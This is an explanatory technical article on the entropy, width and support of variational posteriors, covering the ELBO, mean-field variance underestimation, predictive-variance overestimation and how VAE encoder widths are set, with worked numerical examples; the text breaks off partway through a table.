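# Tuning the Entropy and Support of Variational Posteriors: Between Overconfidence and Uninformative Latent Codes

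## Variational posteriors, their entropy and their support

A variational posterior is a probability distribution that approximates the exact posterior, which is too hard to compute. Both describe the values a hidden quantity could have, given the observed data. The variational posterior usually comes from a simple family such as the Gaussians, and an optimizer adjusts its centre and spread until it is as close to the exact posterior as the family allows. Statisticians use variational posteriors to report how uncertain they are about the unknowns in a model. Engineers use them in variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that compress images, sound or text into short lists of numbers.

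If a variational posterior's spread is too small, a statistician reports an interval narrower than the data justify. If it is too large in a VAE, the codes for different images overlap so much that each code carries little information about its image.

### A room and a cheap thermometer

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within a degree or so of 20 degrees, and the only evidence about the actual temperature is a cheap thermometer on the wall. The actual temperature is a latent variable $z$. Nobody observes it directly, but it explains the observation $x$, the thermometer reading. For convenience, we measure both as differences from 20 degrees.

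A latent-variable model of the room has two parts. The prior $p(z)$ gives the plausible temperatures before anyone looks at the thermometer, and here it is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood $p(x|z)$ gives the plausible readings at each actual temperature. It is a Gaussian centred on $z$ with variance 1/3, so the thermometer is typically off by a little over half a degree. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), which introduced the VAE, uses the same setup, in which a random process draws $z$ from the prior and then draws $x$ from a distribution that depends on $z$.

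Bayes' rule turns the model around and gives the exact posterior, the distribution of $z$ once $x$ is known:

$$p(z|x) = \frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

If the thermometer shows 1.33 degrees above 20, the result is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The best estimate lies between the reading and the usual temperature, and the standard deviation drops from one degree to half a degree.

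The arithmetic is this easy only because both parts of the model are Gaussian and the reading depends linearly on the temperature. In most models of interest, the denominator $p(x)$, called the evidence, is hard to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of $n$ data points that come from $K$ clusters with unknown centres. The evidence is then a sum over all $K^n$ ways of assigning points to clusters. Each term is simple, but with three clusters and a hundred points there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ of them. When the likelihood uses a neural network, a single nonlinear hidden layer is enough to leave the integral for the evidence without a usable solution.

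Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms avoid this problem by drawing samples that follow the exact posterior if they run for long enough, but they tend to be slow on large data sets. Variational inference uses optimization instead of sampling. It searches a chosen family of tractable distributions $q$ for the member closest to $p(z|x)$.

### The evidence lower bound

"Closest" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

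$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means an average over values of $z$ from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. When $p$ is the exact posterior, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is the reverse KL and averages over the approximation, while $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is the forward KL and averages over the exact posterior. Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai (2022), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, point out the practical obstacle to the forward version: it requires an average over the very distribution that nobody can compute.

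The reverse KL contains the exact posterior too, but a short manipulation removes it. Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $z$, averaging it over $q$ changes nothing, and Bayes' rule lets us write it as

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(z|x)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z|x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p(z|x))}.$$

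The KL term cannot be negative, so the other term is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It involves only $q$ and the joint density $p(x,z) = p(x|z)p(z)$, which is easy to evaluate. Because $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $q$, any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. An optimizer can therefore bring $q$ closer to the exact posterior without computing that posterior.

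Splitting the joint density gives the form that most papers use:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The expected log-likelihood is high when $q$ concentrates on values of $z$ that explain the observation, and the KL term is low when $q$ stays near the prior. In a good fit, this KL term is usually well above zero. The error of the approximation is measured by a different KL divergence, which compares $q$ with the posterior instead of the prior.

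It splits further, into a cross-entropy and an entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z)) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z)]}_{\text{cross-entropy with the prior}} - \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{entropy of } q}, \qquad H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)].$$

Entropy measures how spread out $q$ is, in nats when the logarithm is natural. The ELBO is this entropy plus the average of $\log p(x,z)$ under $q$. Without the entropy term, the ELBO would be largest when $q$ is an infinitely thin spike at the most probable $z$, so this term is why a fitted posterior has any width.

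### Gaussian formulas and a worked case

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the entropy is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2).$$

The mean does not affect the entropy, and doubling the standard deviation always adds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative if the distribution is narrow enough, and it depends on the units. Expressing the room's temperature in tenths of a degree would raise the entropy by $\log 10$ without changing anyone's knowledge of the room. KL divergences do not depend on the units, because the change of units cancels.

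Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the divergence term by term. Against a standard normal prior, with a separate mean and variance in each latent dimension $j$, it comes to

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(z)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

For the thermometer's posterior, $q = \mathcal{N}(1, 0.25)$, where 0.25 is the variance, the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) \approx 0.82$ nats. The shift in the mean contributes 0.50 nats and the narrowing contributes 0.32. Subtracting the entropy of 0.73 nats from the cross-entropy of 1.54 nats gives the same answer, up to rounding. With the arguments swapped, the divergence from the prior to $q$ is 2.81 nats, more than three times as large.

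Keeping the mean at 1 and varying only the width shows the ELBO at work. The log evidence for this reading is −1.73.

| Standard deviation of q | Entropy of q | Expected log-likelihood | KL to the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.63 | 1.42 | −2.05 |
| 0.5 (exact posterior) | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.82 | −1.73 |
| 1 | 1.42 | −2.04 | 0.50 | −2.54 |

The bound equals the log evidence when $q$ has the correct width. A narrower $q$ fits the reading better, since fewer of its values lie far from what the thermometer shows, but the KL to the prior rises by more than the expected log likelihood does. Halving the standard deviation from the correct value lowers the bound by 0.32 nats, while doubling it lowers the bound by 0.81. The smaller penalty for a narrow $q$ fits with the observation of Blei and colleagues that variational inference generally underestimates the variance.

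The width of a distribution over several latent variables can be measured in more than one way. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) distinguish the variance of each variable, the precisions (the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix) and the generalized variance (the determinant of the covariance matrix). Two Gaussians of the same dimension have equal entropy exactly when their generalized variances are equal. For example, two independent Gaussian variables with variances 1 and 1 have the same total entropy as two with variances 4 and 0.25, even though each variable's variance differs by a factor of four.

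### Support

The support of a distribution is the set of values to which it gives positive probability or density. A Gaussian's support is the whole real line, however small its variance, while a uniform distribution's support is a bounded interval.

Two distributions can have equal entropy but different support. A standard normal has an entropy of 1.42 nats, and so does a uniform distribution on the interval from −2.07 to 2.07, because the entropy of a uniform distribution is the log of the interval's length. But about 4% of the normal's probability lies outside that interval, where the uniform has zero density. The KL divergence from the uniform to the normal is only 0.21 nats, but from the normal to the uniform it is infinite because of that 4%.

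The effect of a mismatch in support between $q$ and the exact posterior depends on the direction of the KL divergence. *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, explains that the reverse KL is infinite if $q$ puts probability on values that are impossible given the data. The forward KL is infinite if $q$ excludes a region where the exact posterior has some probability. If the hidden quantity is an amount of rainfall, which cannot be negative, every Gaussian $q$ has infinite reverse KL, whatever its variance, because variance does not alter a Gaussian's support. Getting a different support requires choosing a different family or transforming the variable first.

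### Inside a variational autoencoder

Classical variational inference fits a separate $q$ to each observation. A VAE instead uses a single neural network, the encoder, to produce $q$ for every observation, an approach called amortized inference. A second network, the decoder, supplies the likelihood.

1. The encoder takes the image $x$ and outputs two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$. Together they define the Gaussian $q(z|x)$.
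2. The program draws noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal and forms the code $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, dimension by dimension.
3. The decoder takes $z$ and outputs a distribution over images: a probability of being "on" for each black-or-white pixel, for example, or a Gaussian for each continuous one.
4. The program computes the ELBO from the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image and the closed-form KL to the prior, then adjusts the weights of both networks to raise it.

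*Image Modeling* (2026) explains that sampling on its own has no gradient, so an optimizer could not work out how a change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would affect the result. The formula in the second step confines the randomness to $\epsilon$, which makes the code a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and lets the gradient pass from the decoder back into the encoder. In their 2013 experiments, Kingma and Welling found that one noise sample per image was sufficient if each batch was large enough, for instance 100 images.

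Two features of this arrangement affect the width of the approximate posterior. The encoder can output a different variance for every input, and the exact posterior $p(z|x)$ changes during training because it depends on the decoder, whose weights are being updated at the same time. Kingma and Welling (*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, 2019) describe maximizing the ELBO as improving both the generative model and the approximation to that model's posterior.

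### Matching the posterior and keeping the information

A variational posterior can be good in two senses that are easy to confuse. It can match the exact posterior, so that its 90% intervals contain $z$ 90% of the time under the model. Or it can yield a useful code, meaning that a $z$ drawn from $q(z|x)$ carries a lot of information about $x$. The decoder requires this information for reconstruction, and a later task such as classification may require it too.

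A variational posterior can match the exact posterior and still produce uninformative codes. Suppose the decoder's output does not depend on $z$. Then observing $x$ reveals nothing about $z$, and the exact posterior equals the prior for every image. If the prior is standard normal, an encoder that always outputs mean 0 and variance 1 matches it exactly, but its codes carry no information about the images. This is complete posterior collapse. At the other extreme, an encoder could assign each image a very narrow, separate distribution in latent space. The decoder could then identify every image from its code, but these distributions may express more certainty about $z$ than the model supports.

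The information in a code has an exact measure, which requires one more distribution. The aggregate posterior $\bar q(z)$ is the average of $q(z|x)$ over the data set. For a VAE with Gaussian posteriors and $N$ training images it is a mixture of $N$ Gaussians, one per image, and *Balancing Reconstruction Quality and Regularisation in ELBO for VAEs* (2019) describes it as the data distribution in latent space. The mutual information between $x$ and $z$ is then

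$$I(x;z) = H(\bar q) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(q(z|x))\big],$$

the entropy of the whole cloud of codes minus the average entropy of a single image's share of it. If the cloud stays the same size, each nat of entropy that the individual posteriors gain is a nat of information that the codes lose.

Averaged over the data, the ELBO contains this quantity explicitly. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) writes it as

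$$\text{average ELBO} = \mathbb{E}[\log p(x|z)] - I(x;z) - \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Information in the code enters the objective with a minus sign, so a more informative code improves the objective only if it raises the expected log-likelihood by more than the information term lowers it. More information is also not always more useful, since a code can encode pixel noise. Kingma and Welling noted in 2019 that good reconstruction was well known not to be enough on its own for learning useful representations.

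A wide posterior is not necessarily a fault, because whether it is too wide depends on the exact posterior for that input. In the thermometer example, if the readings come from the model, the exact posteriors carry 0.69 nats of information about $z$ on average. With a worse thermometer, whose typical error is three degrees, the exact posterior has a variance of 0.9, only slightly below the prior's, and the information falls to about 0.05 nats. A $q$ with variance 0.25 would then be too narrow. Similarly, if a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7 and the two interpretations correspond to different regions of latent space, the posterior ought to cover both.

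### Posteriors over a network's weights

Blei and colleagues count every unknown as a latent variable, including parameters that govern all the data. In a Bayesian neural network, these parameters are the weights, and their exact posterior given the training set is also generally intractable. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) approximates this posterior with a distribution $q(w)$ over the weights, maximizing the same kind of bound with the same entropy term.

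So the questions about width and support carry over, but there is a single posterior for the whole training set rather than one per image, and a sample of the weights isn't meant to be a code for an input. The important questions are how well $q(w)$ matches the exact posterior and how reliable the network's predictions are when averaged over $q(w)$.

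## Why fitted posteriors are usually too narrow, and when they are not

A fitted posterior is usually too narrow because the family of distributions is too simple to contain the exact posterior, and minimizing the reverse KL selects one of the narrower approximations in that family. Neither cause is enough alone. In the thermometer example, the Gaussian family contained the exact posterior, so minimizing the reverse KL gave the right width. With a different measure of closeness, a family that is too simple can produce a posterior that is too wide.

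### A target with two peaks

The reverse KL averages $\log(q/p)$ over $q$, so it is large if $q$ often produces values where $p$ has very low density. A region where $p$ has probability but $q$ has none adds nothing directly, because no samples from $q$ land there. Researchers call this zero-forcing because $q$ has to be close to zero wherever $p$ is, though it can also be small where $p$ is large.

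*Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2025) uses an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at $-m$ and $m$. When $m = 10$, the mixture's standard deviation is just over 10, nearly all of it due to the distance between the peaks. A Gaussian approximation could match the mean and variance of the right-hand peak, or those of the whole mixture.

| Gaussian q | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
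|---|---|---|
| Mean 10, variance 1 | 0.69 | 99.3 |
| Mean 0, variance 101 | 18.2 | 1.6 |

The wide Gaussian has its highest density at 0, midway between the peaks, where the mixture has almost no density and $\log(q/p)$ is about 48. The narrow Gaussian misses half of the mixture's probability, yet its reverse KL is only $\log 2$. This is because reverse KL averages $\log(q/p)$ over $q$, and the narrow Gaussian has nearly all its probability around one peak, where it is twice as dense as the mixture.

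More generally, if $q$ is proportional to $p$ inside a region that holds a fraction $f$ of $p$'s probability, and is zero outside it, the reverse KL is $\log(1/f)$. Leaving out 99% of a distribution therefore gives a reverse KL of 4.6 nats, about a quarter of the wide Gaussian's value here.

Whether $q$ settles between the peaks or on one of them depends on how far apart they are. Margossian and Saul held the width of $q$ fixed and moved only its centre. With $m = 1$ the midpoint minimizes the reverse KL, but with $m = 10$ it is a local maximum, so an optimizer that starts nearby will move towards one of the peaks. In *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, Margossian and Saul (2023) point out that the resulting error in the variance has no upper limit. Moving the peaks further apart increases the exact variance indefinitely, while $q$ keeps the width of a single peak. For the scrawled digit,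 a Gaussian $q$ may likewise cover only the 1 or only the 7.

### One peak and two correlated variables

A posterior with a single peak can also come out too narrow, usually because of the mean-field assumption, which treats the latent variables as independent, $q(z) = \prod_i q_i(z_i)$. The number of parameters to fit then grows only linearly with the number of variables. A VAE's encoder produces a Gaussian of this form.

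Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the temperatures of two adjoining rooms, and the data determine the difference between them much better than their common level. Let the exact posterior be a Gaussian in which each temperature has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.9. Its contours are long, thin ellipses along the line $z_1 = z_2$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and its inverse, the precision matrix $\Lambda$, are

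$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & -4.74 \\ -4.74 & 5.26 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now fit a mean-field Gaussian with variances $s_1$ and $s_2$. An error in the mean can only increase the reverse KL, so the best $q$ has the exact mean. For $n$ variables, what remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_i s_i \Lambda_{ii} - \sum_i \log s_i + \log|\Sigma| - n\Big].$$

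Increasing $s_i$ raises the first sum, because more of $q$ falls where $p$ is low, and the entropy term $-\log s_i$ falls. The derivative with respect to $s_i$ is zero when $\Lambda_{ii} = 1/s_i$, so

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

*Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) states this precision-matching solution, in which the fitted posterior has the correct values on the diagonal of the precision matrix. In the example, both fitted variances are $1/5.26 = 0.19$, but the correct value is 1. As a result, an interval that should contain a room's temperature 90% of the time contains it only 53% of the time.

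In a Gaussian, $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ is the variance of $z_i$ given all the other variables, so 0.19 is the variance of the first room's temperature when the second's is known. Uncertainty about the second room's temperature contributes the other 0.81 of the full variance of 1, and the mean-field fit leaves this part out.

Zero-forcing explains why $q$ is too narrow. If $q$ had variance 1 in each variable and no correlation, it would often produce pairs such as $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = -1$. Under the exact posterior, a two-degree difference is about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, so such pairs are very unlikely. Without correlation, $q$ can make them rare only by having a smaller variance in both variables.

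Collecting more data does not remove the error. Wang and Blei (2018), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, study a model with a fixed number of parameters as the number of observations grows. Under standard large-sample conditions, the mean-field posterior concentrates around the true parameter values, so its estimates are sound. But when they rescale the posterior to offset this shrinking, its limit is again the precision-matching Gaussian. The fitted and exact widths shrink at the same rate, so the ratio between them does not improve. In their analysis, a Gaussian family that includes correlations also recovers the exact posterior's covariance in the limit.

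### Three measures of width that cannot all be right

A user of a mean-field family can choose a variance other than 0.19. Setting each variance to 1, the variance-matching solution, gives the correct answer for each room separately and minimizes the forward KL. Another option is to choose the variance so that $q$ has the same entropy as the exact posterior. For two variables of equal variance $s$, this requires $s^2 = 0.19$, so $s \approx 0.44$. Some Rényi divergence between the two KLs is minimized at this variance.

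| Posterior | Variance of each variable | Precision | Generalized variance | Entropy error (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision-matching | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| Entropy-matching | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Variance-matching | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.83 | 3.43 |

Each of the fitted posteriors gets one measure right and the other two wrong. Margossian and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem that explains why. If the exact covariance matrix has a non-zero off-diagonal entry, a $q$ with a diagonal covariance matrix can match at most one of the marginal variances, the marginal precisions and the generalized variance. The theorem holds however $q$ was chosen, and neither distribution has to be Gaussian.

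The proof compares the measures in pairs. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a covariance matrix is smaller than the product of its diagonal entries unless the matrix is diagonal. The covariance matrix of $q$ is diagonal, so the two are equal. If $q$ has the correct variances, its generalized variance is therefore too large. In the example, it is 1 instead of 0.19. Applying the same inequality to the precision matrix shows that a $q$ with the correct precisions has too small a generalized variance, here 0.036.

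When variables are correlated, $q$ cannot match both the variances and the precisions of the exact posterior. Under $q$, the product of a variable's variance and its precision is always 1. Under the exact posterior, at least when it is Gaussian, this product is the variable's variance divided by the variance it would have if the other variables were known. That ratio is larger than 1 for any variable that correlates with another, and it is 5.26 in the example.

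Whether a fitted posterior is "too narrow" therefore depends on how uncertainty is measured. Someone who reports an interval for each unknown needs the marginal variances, which the reverse KL estimates poorly when variables are strongly correlated. Physicists who use mean-field methods to estimate a free energy are closer to needing the entropy. Margossian and colleagues also suggest using the precisions to rescale the variables before a Markov chain Monte Carlo run, but they leave testing this to future work.

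### Shrinkage and delinkage

The entropy of a mean-field fit depends on two effects with opposite signs. Its variances are too small, which lowers the entropy. Its variables are independent, which raises the entropy, because correlations confine the exact posterior to a smaller volume. Margossian and Saul's 2023 paper calls these effects shrinkage and delinkage, and separates them as

$$H(p) - H(q) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log \frac{\Sigma_{ii}}{s_i}}_{\text{shrinkage}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{|C|}}_{\text{delinkage}},$$

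where $C$ is the exact correlation matrix. In the two-room example, shrinkage takes away 1.66 nats and delinkage gives back 0.83, so the entropy is 0.83 nats too low.

Both terms are zero or positive, and for a Gaussian target the shrinkage term is always at least as large as the other. At the precision-matching solution every product $s_i\Lambda_{ii}$ equals 1, so the first sum in the reverse KL cancels the $-n$. The remaining divergence equals the entropy gap, which is why 0.83 appears twice in that row of the table. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the fitted entropy cannot exceed the target's.

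The entropy gap per variable can be small even when every fitted variance has a large error. Margossian and Saul consider $n$ variables with the same correlation $\varepsilon$ between every pair. As $n$ grows, the entropy gap per variable goes to zero, but each fitted variance approaches $1 - \varepsilon$ times the correct one.

With a correlation of 0.9 and 64 variables, their formulas give fitted variances of 0.10 and an entropy gap of 0.04 nats per variable, compared with 0.42 for two variables. In 63 of the exact posterior's 64 independent directions, the variance is 0.1, almost exactly what $q$ has. In the remaining direction, where all the variables rise and fall together, the exact variance is 57.7, and $q$ is too narrow by a factor of more than 500. This one direction has little effect on the entropy per variable, but it accounts for nine tenths of each variable's variance, so all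 the marginal variances of $q$ are too small.

The entropy gap can be large under other patterns of correlation, as it was when Margossian and Saul gave ten variables random positions and let the correlation between each pair decay with distance.

### Posteriors that are not Gaussian

The inequalities for the variances and the entropy are theorems about Gaussian targets. To test how well they hold for other targets, Margossian and Saul fitted mean-field Gaussians to the posteriors of five Bayesian models and to one mixture with well-separated peaks. For the Bayesian models, they took the exact variances from long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs. Some fitted variances were too large, for instance in a model of test-preparation programmes at eight schools. But in all six cases, the ratio of exact to fitted variance, averaged over the variables, was above 1.

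The entropy is harder to check, because estimating it for a non-Gaussian posterior requires the evidence, which is unknown. Margossian and Saul could compute only an upper bound on the gap. This bound was positive in every case, which is consistent with the entropy being too low but does not prove it. They also cite a counterexample from Turner and Sahani, in which a Gaussian fitted to a mixture of heavily overlapping Gaussians has too much entropy.

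A badly chosen variational family can still recover some properties of the target $p$ if $p$ is symmetric. A density has even symmetry about a point $\mu$ if it takes the same value at $\mu + \zeta$ and $\mu - \zeta$ for every displacement $\zeta$. Margossian and Saul (2025) prove that minimizing the reverse KL recovers the mean of such a target exactly if $q$ is also symmetric and $\log p$ is concave. The result holds even when $q$ is mean-field or has much thinner tails than $p$.

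When $q$ is centred on $\mu$, the slope of the reverse KL with respect to the centre is an average of the gradient of $\log p$. By symmetry, the gradients at $\mu + \zeta$ and $\mu - \zeta$ are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the slope is zero. Concavity of $\log p$ then ensures that $\mu$ is the only minimum. The mixture with distant peaks is also symmetric, but its log density is not concave, and the reverse KL has a maximum at its centre of symmetry.

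Recovering correlations also requires that the target have elliptical symmetry, meaning that its contours are concentric ellipses of the same shape, and that $q$ come from a family with a full covariance matrix. The fitted covariance is then correct up to a single factor that multiplies every entry. The posterior's overall width may therefore be wrong, but its correlations are right because the factor cancels. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk, 2026) derives the same result from a general condition on symmetries, and *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025) extends the guarantees to targets that are symmetric in only some of their variables.

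Real posteriors are at best approximately symmetric. In a small logistic regression, Margossian and Saul compared the fitted mean of a coefficient with the mean from a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run. The two means agreed when there were no data, because the posterior was then just the symmetric prior, and they agreed again with 128 observations. With four observations, the posterior was asymmetric and the means differed.

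Of eight further targets, the three most symmetric had errors in the mean below 0.03, on a scale where 1 is at least one posterior standard deviation. The error reached 0.68 for a version of the eight-schools model with a very asymmetric posterior. But asymmetry alone does not predict the error well. Two targets with nearly the same asymmetry score had errors of 0.004 and 0.26.

### Predictions that are too uncertain

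In the two-room example, the fitted posterior is also too wide in one direction, which the marginal variances don't show. The exact variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both temperatures rise together, and 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The fitted posterior has a variance of 0.19 in every direction. This is a tenth of the exact variance along the first diagonal and almost twice the exact variance along the second, so $q$ overstates the uncertainty about the difference between the rooms.

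Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that such errors matter for prediction. They analyse Bayesian linear regression, $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$, with unknown weights $w$. Leaving out the noise, the variance of the predicted value at an input $x$ is $x^\top \Sigma x$, where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the weights, so it depends on the width of the posterior in the direction of $x$.

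Training data narrow the posterior most in the directions where the inputs vary most. A mean-field $q$ tends to be too wide in those directions, and new inputs that resemble the training inputs point mainly along them. If the matrix $\Sigma$ from the two-room example described two regression weights, the training inputs would lie mostly along the line $x_1 = -x_2$, and the predictions there would depend on the well-determined difference $w_1 - w_2$.

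The main theorem states that the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one. Let $\tau^2$ be the noise variance, $N$ the number of training inputs, $n$ the number of weights and $1/\alpha$ the prior variance of each weight. The exact precision matrix is $\Lambda = X^\top X/\tau^2 + \alpha I$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Solving for $X^\top X$ and averaging $x^\top \Sigma x$ over the training inputs gives

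$$\text{exact average} = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\big(n - \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \text{fitted average} = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\big(n - \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,S\big),$$

where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of fitted variances and the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second formula uses precision matching, which makes the products $s_i\Lambda_{ii}$ add up to $n$. The marginal variances in $S$ are too small, so less is subtracted and the fitted average is larger. The familiar underestimate of the weights' variances is thus the direct cause of the overestimate in prediction.

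With a prior variance of 2 for each weight, the exact average in the example is $1.00\,\tau^2/N$ and the fitted average is $1.81\,\tau^2/N$. The overestimate would be small if the data constrained the weights much more tightly than the prior did in every direction, because $\alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ would then be close to zero.

The theorem assumes Gaussian noise of known variance, a correct model, centred inputs, and a prior with the same variance for every weight and no correlations. It covers only the average over training inputs, so the predictive variance can still be too small at individual ones. If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the fit is again too narrow, and its average predictive variance in the example is 0.38, compared with 2 for the exact posterior.

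Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratios of fitted to exact variance along the principal axes of the exact posterior always average 1, so overestimates along some axes offset underestimates along others. In the example, the ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. When there are many weights and the data constrain only a few directions, a very large overestimate in those few can offset slight underestimates in the many unconstrained directions.

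In an extreme case, all the training inputs lie on the line where every feature has the same value. Each fitted precision is then the average of the exact precisions over all directions. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data reduce the exact variance along that line to 0.01. The fitted variance along the line is 0.02 with two weights, but 0.91 with 1,024 weights, which is close to the prior variance. It approaches the prior variance as more weights are added, provided that the exact variance along the line stays fixed.

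In simulations of this case, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, the mean-field posterior with 1,024 weights predicted new data from the same line far worse than a single best estimate of the weights with no uncertainty. For test inputs at right angles to the line, the fitted variance was too small with two weights but about right with 1,024, because both the fitted and the exact posterior were then close to the prior in those directions.

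The effect also appears when the regression fits a curve. Odgers and colleagues modelled a wavy function as a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps. The exact posterior gave nearly the same predictions with 16 bumps as with 1,024. The mean-field uncertainty band was close to the exact one with 16 bumps and much too wide with 1,024.

On several standard regression data sets, using 500 bumps and 15 random splits of the data, they multiplied the fitted covariance by a factor, a kind of temperature, chosen to bring its predictions closest to the exact ones. The best factor for training inputs and similar test inputs was below 1 on every data set and by every measure of closeness they tried. For test inputs outside the range of the training data, it was always higher than for these inputs, and often above 1.

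It is less certain how much of this carries over to neural networks. Odgers and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Coker and colleagues that the predictions of certain mean-field Bayesian networks return to the prior as the layers get wider, even near the training data. Odgers and colleagues also trained two networks on the same one-dimensional data, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, and the larger network had much wider uncertainty bands. The linear theory predicts this pattern, but neither network's exact posterior was available for comparison, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the extra width is error.

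## What sets the width of an encoder's posterior

In the two-room example and the regressions, $q$ approximated the exact posterior of a fixed model. Training a VAE also changes the decoder, and with it the exact posterior. The width of the encoder's posterior therefore depends on the KL weight, the decoder noise and the variance of the data, as well as on the family of $q$.

### A balance between two terms

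Each standard deviation $\sigma_j$ that the encoder outputs affects both terms of the training objective. The KL to the prior is smallest at $\sigma_j = 1$, the prior's standard deviation. The expected log-likelihood is usually highest near $\sigma_j = 0$, because noise in the code makes the reconstruction worse. This effect is larger when the decoder's output changes strongly with $z_j$. If the output barely changes, a wide posterior barely lowers the expected log-likelihood.

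For a linear decoder, the balance has an exact solution. Suppose the decoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $Uz$ and variance $\eta^2$ for every pixel, the prior is standard normal and the KL term has weight $\beta$. If $q$ has covariance $S$, the terms of the objective that contain $S$ are

$$-\frac{1}{2\eta^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(U^\top U S) - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\mathrm{tr}\,S - \log|S|\big).$$

The first term is the extra squared error that noise in the code causes, and the rest comes from the KL. Setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives

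$$S = \Big(I + \frac{U^\top U}{\beta\eta^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

In one dimension, with decoder slope $u$, the variance is $1/(1 + u^2/(\beta\eta^2))$. The thermometer has a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1/3, so $\beta = 1$ gives 0.25, the variance of the exact posterior. Raising $\beta$ to 2 gives 0.4, which is too wide. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves that $\beta = 1$ brings $q$ closest to the exact posterior for any fixed decoder.

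For a mean-field $q$, the best variance in dimension $j$ is $1/(1 + \|u_j\|^2/(\beta\eta^2))$, where $u_j$ is the $j$-th column of $U$. At $\beta = 1$, this is the precision-matching solution.

The image $x$ does not appear in any of these formulas, so a linear decoder leads to the same posterior width for every image, even if the encoder can output a different width for each one. A nonlinear decoder can have different slopes in different parts of latent space. If $q$ is narrow enough for the decoder to be almost linear across it, the formula still holds approximately, with the local slopes in place of $U$.

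### When the decoder learns too

Suppose the data are one-dimensional with mean 0 and variance 4, and the decoder noise is fixed at $\eta^2 = 1$. Noise in the code makes $z$ a less reliable guide to $x$, so the best decoder has a flatter slope. A flatter slope makes a wide posterior less costly, and $q$ widens further. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, solve for the point where this process settles. Here it is $u^2 = 4 - \beta$ for $\beta$ up to 4, so the posterior variance is

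$$\frac{1}{1 + (4-\beta)/\beta} = \frac{\beta}{4}.$$

| KL weight β | Squared decoder slope | Variance of q | Variance of the exact posterior | Average reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
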